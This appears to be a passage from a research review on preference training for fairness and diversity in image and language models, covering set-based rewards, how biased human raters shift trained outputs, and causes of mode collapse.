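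Li and colleagues proposed a way for people to build the preferred sets. A judge would start with a set of pictures from the model and see one picture replaced at a time. The judge would accept each change that made the set fairer and stop when the set looked balanced. They left this for later because qualified judges would cost too much.

### When labels are noisy

Wang and colleagues also found that larger sets help when labels are unreliable. They collected five answers per prompt from Llama 3 70B and five from the smaller Llama 3 8B, and labelled the larger model's answers as preferred. The larger model is better on average, but some of its answers are worse, so this label is often wrong for a single pair. Training on two or three answers from each model gave better results than training on one.

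GPT-4o then labeled the sets, to simulate labels without noise. The advantage disappeared, apart from a slight gain with two answers, probably because unusually good and bad answers partly cancel out within a set. If the larger model's answers are better by half a standard deviation on average, one random answer from it beats one from the smaller model 64% of the time, but the average of five beats the average of five from the smaller model 79% of the time.

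The noise here came from applying one label to every answer from a model, and the researchers measured overall quality, not balance. Using more answers doesn't correct a rater who consistently prefers the wrong kind of set. *GroupDPO* (2026) also found that comparing groups of responses worked better than comparing single pairs, and that moderately sized groups gave most of the benefit. But it too concerns the quality of responses.

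### Methods since 2025

Later methods mostly replace the preferred set with a formula that software can calculate. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to count the pictures in each category in a set of N pictures. With two categories, each picture gets a reward of log[(N − N₁)/N₁], where N₁ is the number of pictures in its category. If two of eight pictures show women and the rest show men, each picture of a woman gets +1.10 and each picture of a man gets −1.10. In an even set every picture gets zero, which gives training a clear stopping point. Training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on the paper's fairness index, which covers gender, age and race, from 0.52 to 0.68.

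Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a set for covering every category. If each picture belongs to exactly one category, the expected number of categories in a set of k is

$$\sum_d \left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right]$$

where q_d is the model's share of category d. With k = 1 the sum is always 1, so a single picture gives the model no reason to diversify. With two genders and k = 2, it is 1.11 for a model that draws 6% women, 1.42 at 30% and 1.50 at an even split. A picture earns credit only for what its set would lose without it. In a set of seven men and one woman, the woman gets all the credit.

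Onoda and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with five racial categories. The fairness score, measured with a classifier not used in training, rose from 0.49 before training to 0.77 after. A count-based method modelled on the one in *HoloFair* reached 0.56. These scores combine pictures from 200 occupations, so opposite skews in different occupations can cancel out. The change within single prompts was smaller. The share of 16-picture sets that included all five categories rose from 9% to 19%, while a model that drew all five equally often would reach 86%. Their method can't add a category that the model never draws, and they left human evaluation for later.

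Similar work has been done on text. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a quality reward with a learned measure of whether responses differ in meaning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has a model write several answers in one response and rewards it for how many match a list of correct answers. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) describes two more versions of DPO that compare groups of responses, and one of these versions weights the groups.

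Training methods have advanced considerably since 2024, particularly in assigning credit. Evidence on human labels has advanced less, because the newer experiments use labels from classifiers, language models and answer lists.

### What biased raters would teach

Suppose a developer asked raters which of two sets is closer to an even split, trained the model on their choices, generated new sets and repeated the process. If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training would stop when the model's sets looked even to the raters. In the log-odds model, with a slope of 0.6 and a fixed point of 60%, a true share of 43% looks like 50% to raters. The trained model would therefore learn to draw women 43% of the time, though this result is derived rather than observed.

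More generally, training stops when the true share looks to the raters like the share they want. The formula for correcting estimates with reference sets gives the true share at that point. The table uses a slope of 0.6 throughout.

| Share of women that raters want | Raters' fixed point, p₀ | Share at which training stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 68% |
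| 16% | 50% | 6% |
| 87% | 50% | 96% |

Rescaling does no harm when the target is the fixed point, the share that raters estimate correctly. Raters who pull every estimate toward one half can still train a model to produce an even split. But if they wanted 16% women, to match US engineers, they would train the model to produce 6%, because a set with 6% women would look to them like one with 16%.

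The error can appear even in one comparison. With a fixed point of 60%, a set with three women among eight looks like 46% women, and a set with four looks like 54%. A rater who compares those impressions with 50% will narrowly prefer the set with three, a mistake that counting would avoid.

The judge in Li and colleagues' proposal would stop at the same point, because they would accept changes only until the set looked balanced. Software can make the same kind of error. If a classifier labels 90% of women correctly but also labels 20% of men as women, its count will show an even split when women make up only 43% of the set.

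### Raters' taste for typical text

Raters can also narrow a model's output without judging diversity at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text and that training turns this preference into repetition. They model the reward for a response as its true value plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. The best model under the usual drift penalty is then

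$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1 and common responses become more common. Suppose the starting model tells one of two equally good jokes 80% of the time and the other 20%. With an exponent of 2, the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, and the first joke's share rises to 94%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the more predictable response more helpful, with estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65 depending on the language model used to measure predictability. A response that was more predictable by one standard deviation had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

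At β = 0.1, the illustrative value used earlier, an advantage that small would multiply the model's odds of choosing the more predictable response by at least 33. But the estimates can't be used directly in the exponent, because the researchers measured average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Predictable text may be clearer or better organised, so raters may have good reason to call it more helpful, and some of what the researchers count as bias could be reasonable judgment.

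A broader test in *Verbalized Sampling* raises another doubt. It used five language models to measure how often the preferred response in a dataset was also the more probable one. The rate was 52–56% for summaries that people had compared and 56–61% for responses that people had rated, but it was also 58–60% for responses that GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4's labels showed the effect about as strongly as people's ratings did, so human psychology can't be the whole explanation unless GPT-4 learned the preference from people. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training after the initial stage made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how strongly they preferred predictable writing when judging. This counts against the idea that such training passes the preference on to models.

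Other researchers put more weight on the training method. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that a model can always maximise an ordinary reward by giving a single answer, even if the reward contains no bias. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of two answers that people like almost equally, where pure reward maximisation produces only the slightly better one. A penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this effect, and it preserves the starting shares when two answers have exactly the same reward. However, a preference for typical text would break such ties in favour of the more common answer, so the two explanations are more complementary than competing.

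Researchers also disagree about which stage of training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on example responses preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) instead links the loss of diversity to training models to follow instructions. When prompted to choose among options with equal probability, such models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples can make a model's outputs either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and data.

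To reduce repetition, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of one response. In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times the level from direct prompts. This is good evidence that trained models can still produce varied text, but it doesn't show what made them repetitive, because the same result would be expected whatever the cause. A stronger test of the cause would be to train two models on the same comparisons, with one model's labels adjusted to remove the raters' preference for predictable text. If that model stayed much more diverse than the other, the raters' preference would be the likely cause.
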